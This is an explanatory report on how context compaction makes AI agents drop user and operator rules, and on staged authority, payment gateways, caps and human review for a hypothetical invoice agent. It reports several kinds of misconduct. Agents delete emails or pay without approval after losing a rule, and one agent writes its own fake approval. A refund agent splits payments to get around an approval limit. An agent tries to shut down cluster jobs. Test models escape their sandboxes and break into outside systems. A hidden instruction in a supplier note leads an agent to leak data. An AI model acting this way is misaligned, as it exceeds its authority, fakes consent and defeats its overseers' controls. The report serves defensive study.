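In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the deletion of instructions directly. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then did harmless work until the harness compacted its history. The agent was then asked to do something the rule prohibited, such as send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's action, so the main result didn't depend on another model's judgment.

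None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs on average. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, and zero for GLM-5.1. Models that had never received the rule took the prohibited action 47 percent of the time, so compaction removed more than half of the rule's effect.

Whether agents followed the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. Three other models judged whether it had been kept in 81 compacted runs, though one was no help because it marked the rule as missing every time. Agents broke the rule in 40 percent of the 63 runs whose summaries had dropped it, and in none of the 18 whose summaries had kept it. Chen got stronger evidence by editing the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same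 summary.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Three different agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7 to 13 percent of runs. When GLM-5.1 worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53 percent of runs. The difference is large, though each figure comes from only 15 runs. A team that switches to a cheaper summarizer after testing could make its agent much less reliable without changing the agent's model.

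Violations rose most for company-specific rules, from zero to 50 percent, compared with an increase of 6 percentage points for general safety rules such as not deleting a live database. Models often refuse to do dangerous things even without a rule, but a model can't apply a particular company's spending limit unless someone states it. When Chen tested a rule requiring approval for purchases above $100, violations rose by 43 percentage points. The invoice company's $10,000 rule is also a company-specific spending limit.

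Where the harness stored the rule also mattered. Many harnesses don't compact the **system message**, the operator's instructions at the start of the context, and rules stored there lost none of their effect. In the same tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message, which is where Yue had typed hers. The increase was 45 points for rules in the agent's memory and 33 points for rules in a tool's output.

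The 30 percent figure depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Longer summaries would probably have produced a lower figure, but Chen compacted the history only once in most tests. When Chen compacted it four times, violations reached 78 percent.

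Results with existing agent software were at least as bad. With the summarizer from LangMem, an agent memory toolkit, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent. GLM-5.1 had never broken a rule after ordinary compaction in Chen's main test, but that result did not carry over to LangMem.

### Repeating the inbox incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on Yue's account. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, totaling about 157,000 tokens, and gave an agent tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing until told to. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using the same summarizing prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a message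 such as "Keep going", which didn't authorize any deletions.

| | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. In one example, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. The agent then deleted 10 of those emails.

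The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent runs would be, because they share only 20 summaries. The researchers ran the agent up to the point of compaction 20 times, then continued each run five times, with a different message each time. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8 percent). The first figure is close to Chen's 40 percent, although the task and model were different. The agent had no failures before compaction, but that result also comes from only 20 runs and is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent.

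Restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half, but 13 sessions still had them. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The rest of the summary may be partly responsible. If it presents deletion as the goal, the agent has to reconcile that goal with a rule that forbids deletion.

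### What summaries keep

Wang and colleagues also tested how often summaries keep instructions in general. They wrote 15 rules, such as "use metric units" or "show me every email before you send it", and placed them at the start of records of three kinds of work. The records were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. Another model checked whether each summary still contained each rule, and its results matched a person's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

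| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, general prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma 4, general prompt | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

On average, 17 percent of the rules were kept across all the tests, but that figure includes two crude methods that kept almost nothing, so the range is more informative. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the rules in the research records but only 7 percent in the chats. That prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, so asking for the rules isn't enough. A team that tested its summarizer only on research tasks would have had no warning that it would lose most of the rules in chats.

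Each chat record joins well over a hundred separate conversations, so a summarizer might reasonably assume that a rule from the first no longer applies, even though the rules began with "For the rest of this session". But the 100,000-token research records were single, continuous tasks, and they also lost most of their rules.

Summaries lost more of the rules as histories grew longer. In the tool-use records, summaries kept up to about 90 percent of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, the figure was 59 percent at 50,000 tokens and 36 percent at 100,000. This summarizer wrote about 530 tokens for the shortest histories and 630 for the longest, so it was fitting ten times as much material into nearly the same space.

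A rule's position also mattered. In the 100,000-token tool-use records, this summarizer kept 36 percent of rules from the beginning, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. People usually state their rules at the start, where the summarizer lost them most often. Calling a rule important helped somewhat, and so did repeating it, though the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions.

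Wang and colleagues studied 126 real instructions from requests for software changes. No summarizer kept more than 29 percent of them. Still, a model given two possible next steps after compaction chose the one that followed the instruction in 80 to 86 percent of cases, compared with 93 to 98 percent when the instruction was restated. Many sensible instructions ask for what a model would probably do anyway, so losing them does little harm.

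### Good scores with missing rules

These results come mostly from smaller models and artificial tests. Salle and colleagues gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They set the harness to compact the context at limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, the harness compacted GPT-5.4's context about 15 times per run and Opus 4.6's about 5 times. At the highest, it compacted each model's context at most twice.

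Their scores barely changed, except that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 and above. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

Rules disappeared from the models' summaries as the program-building task went on. The task prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the first summary, two from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that drops out rarely returns. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.

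Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly. The goal doesn't change, and the agent can reread its files on disk to see what it has done. The rules exist only in the context, but losing them has little or no effect on a score that measures the finished program.

In 44 real programming sessions, summaries kept 81 percent of users' instructions. They dropped only 6 percent of the descriptions of what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to ask first was about how to work. The summarizers seem to keep what an agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without an instruction like Yue's.

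It is much less clear that the missing rules caused violations. In the program-building task, agents broke a rule after 0.6 percent of the summaries that had dropped it and 0.3 percent of those that had kept it. With only 26 violations in total, this difference could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar in the real sessions, where agents violated 7 of the 24 instructions that summaries had dropped and 26 of the 137 they had kept. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, it broke a rule before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused that violation.

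These low rates are consistent with Chen's 40 percent. A summary that omits a rule causes harm only if a situation the rule covers arises and the agent then does the wrong thing. Chen made such a situation arise every time, while in Salle and colleagues' real sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again.

For the invoice company, the situation would arise regularly. Suppose 1 invoice in 100 is for more than $10,000, the rule is missing half of the time, and an agent without it pays 40 percent of such invoices without asking. The share of all invoices that it pays without the required approval is

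0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

At 100,000 invoices a month, that is 200 large payments no clerk has approved. Most would probably be correct, so the company's accuracy figures might look fine.

### Whether length alone does harm

The studies disagree about how well agents follow a rule that is still in a long context. Chen found no violations by GLM-5.1 when the rule was still in the context, and concluded that length wasn't responsible, but that context was only 5,900 tokens long. Gamage saw large declines in compliance within 35,000 tokens, though only for some models and rules.

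Wang and colleagues found that length alone, at 100,000 tokens, greatly weakened a rule's effect. They asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between two actions, one of which followed the rule. Without any rule, it chose that action 46 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the kind of record. With the rule at the start of the full, uncompacted record, the figure rose only to 59 to 71 percent. With the rule after a summary, just before the question, the figure was at least 93 percent. For Qwen3 and Gemma 4, a rule at the start of the full tool-use records made almost no difference.

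But in the same researchers' inbox experiment, the agent obeyed the rule in all 20 runs up to 100,000 tokens. One likely reason is that the rule was about deleting emails, and the agent was deciding which emails to delete throughout the session. In the other test, the rule usually had nothing to do with the work until the final question. If this is right, the rules most at risk are those that rarely apply, such as the invoice company's $10,000 limit, which would matter for only one invoice in a hundred.

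The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context, which raised the chance of breaking at least one rule by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 7 for Llama 3.3. Descriptions of bland monitoring tools that were at least as long produced 38 percent of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama. These are small effects in two models, but they suggest that a token count can't predict when an agent will stop following a rule.

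None of this shows how well the newest models follow a rule across several hundred thousand tokens. Salle and colleagues used contexts of that length, but they compared task scores, which wouldn't show whether a model had stopped following a rule.

### Keeping the rule in the context

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in the system message. In Chen's comparison of defenses, agents broke the rules in 40 percent of runs after ordinary compaction and in none when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. This suits rules that a company knows in advance, but it doesn't cover rules that people add during the work. It wouldn't have helped Yue unless she had moved her instruction there. It also protects a rule only from deletion. Gamage's rules came from a file that the model read during the session, so that study doesn't show whether rules in a system message become diluted.

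**Pinning** extends the same protection to other rules. The harness keeps a list of rules outside the conversation and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven of Chen's models and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents didn't become overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the context. By the rule of three, zero violations in 189 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6 percent, which would still matter at the invoice company's volume.

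Pinning has two known weaknesses. It can't protect an unstated expectation, because someone has to state the rule clearly enough for the harness to copy it. The agent may also believe a later message that falsely claims to come from the operator and cancels the rule. Such messages raised violations from zero to 17 percent. Labeling the pinned rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced violations only to 10 percent, because a model can't reliably tell who wrote a message from its text alone.

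The harness also has to find the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each of the user's messages as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This method kept 90 to 95 percent of the rules, and agents chose the action that followed the rule in 93 to 96 percent of tests, up from about 54 percent. In the chat records, telling the summarizer to preserve every rule kept at most 38 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for the separate list.

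The list was least reliable for rules about what an agent may do, the kind Yue gave. It left out about 12 percent of these, and 17 percent in the chats. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would also miss a rule in a policy file, such as the one in Gamage's tests. Someone also has to remove rules that no longer apply, or the agent may keep waiting for approval it has already received.

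Compacting earlier looks attractive because summaries of short histories keep more rules. But it also means compacting more often. If each summary of 10,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of keeping a rule, the chance that the rule survives ten of them is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent

That is about the same as the 36 percent for a single summary of 100,000 tokens. The calculation assumes every summary carries the same risk, which may be too pessimistic if a rule that survives one summary is more likely to survive the next. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which schedule is better over a whole session.

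Gamage proposes restating prohibitions every few turns, before compliance falls to half. Compliance reached that level at about turn 11 for Mistral and turn 7 for Qwen. Half is a very low standard for a rule about money, and Gamage doesn't report testing the remedy. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule once still left 13 sessions with deletions.

All these remedies put the rule back in the model's context, but the model may still not follow it. A tool that blocks email deletions and payments until a person approves them doesn't depend on that context.

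### Testing with a full context

To test for lost instructions before release, a team can fill the context to its live length with old emails or invoices, use the same summarizer as the live system, and compact as many times as a full day's work would require. Lowering the compaction limit to 10,000 tokens, so that even a toy inbox triggers compaction, would show whether the agent can continue afterward. But it would also make the summarizer look far better than it is, because summaries of 10,000-token contexts kept up to 90 percent of the rules, while summaries of 100,000-token contexts kept far fewer.

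The team should also read the summaries instead of waiting for the agent to break a rule. In Salle and colleagues' program-building runs, rules were missing in 79 percent of the cases they checked, but agents broke them in only about 1 case in 190. A test of 20 summaries would almost certainly have revealed missing rules, but probably no violations. Similarly, Israeli recordings revealed the Patriot's clock error before the failure at Dhahran.

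## Moving an agent from test data to live authority in 2026

A sandbox test with a full context can reveal that the agent has lost an instruction, but eventually the invoice company has to decide whether the agent may handle real money. The company can use a canary release to control how many invoices the agent gets, and it can also control what the agent may do with each one, from suggesting a payment to sending it unsupervised.

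### Steps of growing authority

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, has four levels of authority. An agent first recommends actions, then acts with approval, then acts alone within a defined mandate, and finally handles broader tasks under general supervision. The framework separates evidence that an agent can do a job from permission to do it. Permission also requires someone to accept the remaining risk. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents should advance based on proven reliability rather than an assumption that they are ready.

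The table divides the invoice agent's progress into six steps. The conditions are examples, not an industry standard.

| Step | What the agent may do | What the company requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Test data of live size | Use stand-in tools | A sandbox with no live passwords and no route to the bank |
| Shadow mode | Read live invoices and propose payments that nobody acts on | The agent finishes a simulated day of 500 invoices without losing a rule |
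| Drafts only | Prepare payments that clerks check and enter themselves | Clerks have reviewed every case in which they and the agent disagreed |
| Actions with approval | Send a payment once a clerk approves it | A second clerk has checked 1,000 random drafts and found no wrong account numbers |
| Actions within limits | Pay known suppliers without approval, up to $1,000 each and $10,000 a day | Clerks catch most planted errors, and the limits and stop button work in a drill |
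| Wider authority | Pay larger amounts and new suppliers | Suppliers have confirmed several months of payments |

The test data should be as messy as live data, with photographs, duplicates, credit notes and forged notices of new bank details. Running the agent on a full day of this data can expose rules it loses when its context is compacted and formats it can't read. The test can't show how suppliers will respond, and it won't include a kind of fraud that nobody at the company has seen.

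*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, treats shadow mode as the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. Shadow mode can reveal the agent's errors, missing data, fragile connections and corrections that employees make without recording them. For instance, a clerk may know that one supplier always leaves a digit off its order numbers. But shadow mode can't show the company what happens after the agent pays someone.

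When the agent writes drafts, clerks' corrections show some of its mistakes, but probably not all, because a busy clerk may copy a wrong account number without noticing. Drafting also doesn't test the agent's connection to the bank. The approval step does, but a month without a wrong payment could mean either that the agent made no mistakes or that the clerks caught them.

Once the agent can pay within limits, the company sees how it performs when nobody checks payments beforehand. But the limits also restrict what the company can learn. A year of correct $200 payments to known suppliers is weak evidence about how the agent will handle a $50,000 invoice from a new supplier, much as Ariane 4's flights were weak evidence about Ariane 5. Giving the agent wider authority provides the missing evidence but raises the risk, and a rare fault or a new fraud may still take years to appear. If the company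 changes the agent's model or summarizer, it should repeat the earlier steps before restoring the agent's authority.

Some guidance would stop the invoice agent well before the last step. *The Integrator Advantage* recommends a report on unusual invoices as a pilot project but lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments through the agent, and the logs look legitimate. A company that goes beyond this advice needs a good reason to think it can keep the losses small.

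### Bounding the loss whatever the error rate

Suppose the agent can pay out at most $10,000 a day, and the company always notices a wrong payment and stops the agent within two days.

Maximum loss = $10,000 × 2 = $20,000

The payment cap limits the loss even if every payment is wrong. A bound inferred from clean tests is usually much lower but less reliable. At an average of $200 per payment, the agent makes 50 payments a day, as in the 1 percent canary. The 300 clean tests put the error rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the company would expect at most one wrong payment, or about $200, in 100 payments over two days. This estimate assumes that live invoices resemble the test invoices. If a criminal finds a forged notice that the agent always accepts, the error rate could approach 100 percent, and the loss over those two days could reach the cap of $20,000.

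The cap also depends on assumptions. Two days has to be the longest the company could take to notice a failure, not the usual time. If the company relies on suppliers to complain after a month, the maximum loss becomes 20 working days of payments, or $200,000. Having a clerk compare each day's 50 account numbers with records the agent can't edit would justify the two-day figure. The limit also has to cover any 24-hour period. If the counter resets at midnight, a 48-hour failure can fall on three calendar days and cost $30,000. The limit also has to be enforced, which Knight Capital's was not in 2012.

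As the agent takes on more work, the maximum possible loss grows. Paying all 5,000 daily invoices at the same average amount would require a cap of $1 million a day, so two days of errors could cost $2 million. If the company set an hourly cap of $125,000 and noticed errors within two hours, it could lose at most $250,000. If it can't detect errors that quickly, it has to rely increasingly on evidence about the error rate, although by then it has many live payments to learn from.

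A spending cap limits only the harm an agent can do by spending. The agent could still email one supplier's prices to a competitor. It could also enter a wrong account number in the company's records, and clerks would then send money to that account, outside the agent's cap. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay, a supplier may stop delivering.

A cap also can't bring money back, and it doesn't help with some irreversible actions because even one can do too much damage. The agent at PocketOS removed the production database with a single deletion.

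A company with many agents has to count their payments together, because ten agents with separate daily caps of $10,000 could lose $200,000 in two days. The agents probably run on the same model, so a forgery that fools one is likely to fool the others. A single agent can also get around a limit on individual payments by splitting a large one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that avoids the approval rule for large refunds by issuing many small credits. Its remedy is to require approval for any action that gives away value, whichever tool the agent uses.

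### Enforcing limits outside the model

These bounds hold only if the agent can't exceed its limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the deleted inbox as a sign that writing a limit in an agent's instructions doesn't always enforce it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway, a separate program that every action has to pass through. For the invoice company, it could work as follows:

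1. The agent asks the gateway to pay a supplier $640. Only the gateway has the bank password.
2. The gateway checks the supplier, the amount and what remains of the daily limit. It then sends the payment, refuses it or holds it for approval.
3. If the payment needs approval, a clerk sees exactly what the agent wants to send and why. The approval covers only that payment and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for a different one.
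4. After repeated refusals, the gateway cuts the agent off and passes the case to a person.

The same design lets agents make changes freely in development, but requires them to notify someone in staging and get approval in production. The gateway blocks all deletions in production.

A stop command should also go to the gateway, not to the agent as Summer Yue's did. The gateway can reject all further requests whether or not the agent cooperates. It can't recall payments it has already sent, but it could hold each payment for a day before sending it, as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours.

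This delay could determine which payments need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent ask a person whenever any of these is true:

- its chance of success is below a threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost is above its spending limit

The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so under this rule every payment would need approval unless a delay made it reversible. The first condition is unreliable if the agent estimates its own chance of success, because an agent fooled by a forged notice will be confident of success.

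Official guidance increasingly favors enforcing limits from outside the agent. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim guidance on agents. It tells organizations to choose a level of autonomy before anything else and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. These include giving agents only the access they need, building ways to terminate them quickly and verifying containment before letting them resume. The agencies also advise assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so the invoice agent should have no way to edit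 the gateway's settings.

A gateway that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, so every check passes. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. When they used it to block actions, the share of test cases in which one agent carried out a prohibited action fell from 43.3 to 5 percent.

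### How well people review an agent's requests

Approval protects the company only if clerks notice bad requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a later figure of 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or plans more often need changes.

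Three experiments in 2026 gave people requests that they should have refused.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Requests to refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
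| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in automating approvals. But clerks would probably face a similar situation, with a rare wrong payment among hundreds of correct ones. In the other two experiments, 39 to 50 percent of the requests were bad, which may have kept people alert. Clerks do have the advantage of knowing their suppliers.

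In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers did best when the prompt repeated the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the agent's steps. They also took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Reviewers who saw a plain log with the same facts did nearly as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

Yan asked another group to write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests the rules sent back to them. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. In a third group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them.

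The invoice company therefore can't treat a high approval rate as proof that its agent is ready for more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that reviewers may keep approving because of fatigue and pressure to deliver. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch.

Suppose the company adds 50 false payment requests, which the gateway will never send, to the month's queue. If clerks catch 30 of them, their detection rate is 60 percent. If they also catch 12 of the agent's real mistakes, the agent probably made about 20 (12 / 0.6), and about 8 went through. The estimate assumes that the false requests are as hard to spot as the real mistakes.

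### What the checking costs

One objection to limits and approvals is that they make an agent less useful and exhaust the people who review its work. At 33 seconds each, approving 5,000 invoices a day would take 46 hours, a full day's work for nearly six clerks. Users who tire of prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

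One solution is to ask for human review less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers 500, because the reviewer will read all five. If the invoice company sends its clerks only the 1 percent of invoices above $10,000, the clerks have 50 to review a day, which takes less than half an hour. But a criminal who knows the threshold will forge smaller invoices, so the company still needs the daily cap.

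Another solution is to have a second model review the agent's actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 commands, or 89 percent. People caught only 6 of the commands it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943.

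An earlier version did less well on real cases, letting through 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The system usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For most other work, it made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

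A third approach is to supervise the agent instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can step in when necessary instead of requiring approval of every action.

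This argument suits programming, where people can usually test the work and undo it. But a clerk supervising the invoice agent can stop a payment only while the gateway is still holding it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in finance than in software.

Companies can also check agents too much. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a budget of money, risk and human attention, which a company can waste by delegating either too much or too little. Breeanna Whitehead, an AI operations consultant, told Goldman that people tend either to trust agents too much and clean up afterward, or to check everything and wonder why AI has made more work. She recommends deciding in advance which tasks to delegate fully, which need a quick review and which people should keep.

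### Developers' use of their own models

AI companies use their own models internally before releasing them. The agents may have very wide authority at this stage, even though it can look like early testing because the users are few and know that the model is unfinished. In one session at Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of AI chips.

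After its models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It then added several layers:

- A classifier watches for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
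- Before a test, the evaluators confirm that the sandbox has no way out. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The prompt tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet access. If the claim is wrong, the instruction still applies.

Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most of its employees' use of agents and began building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It searched records of recent internal tests and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

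In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use rather than release them, and some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

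Internal use reduces some risks, since criminals can't simply sign up for the model, and the company can record everything the model does and shut it down. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The evidence from 2026 supports this, since unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Keeping a model internal doesn't limit what its agents can reach. It may also give outside researchers fewer chances to find faults that the company has missed.

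Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back models even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.
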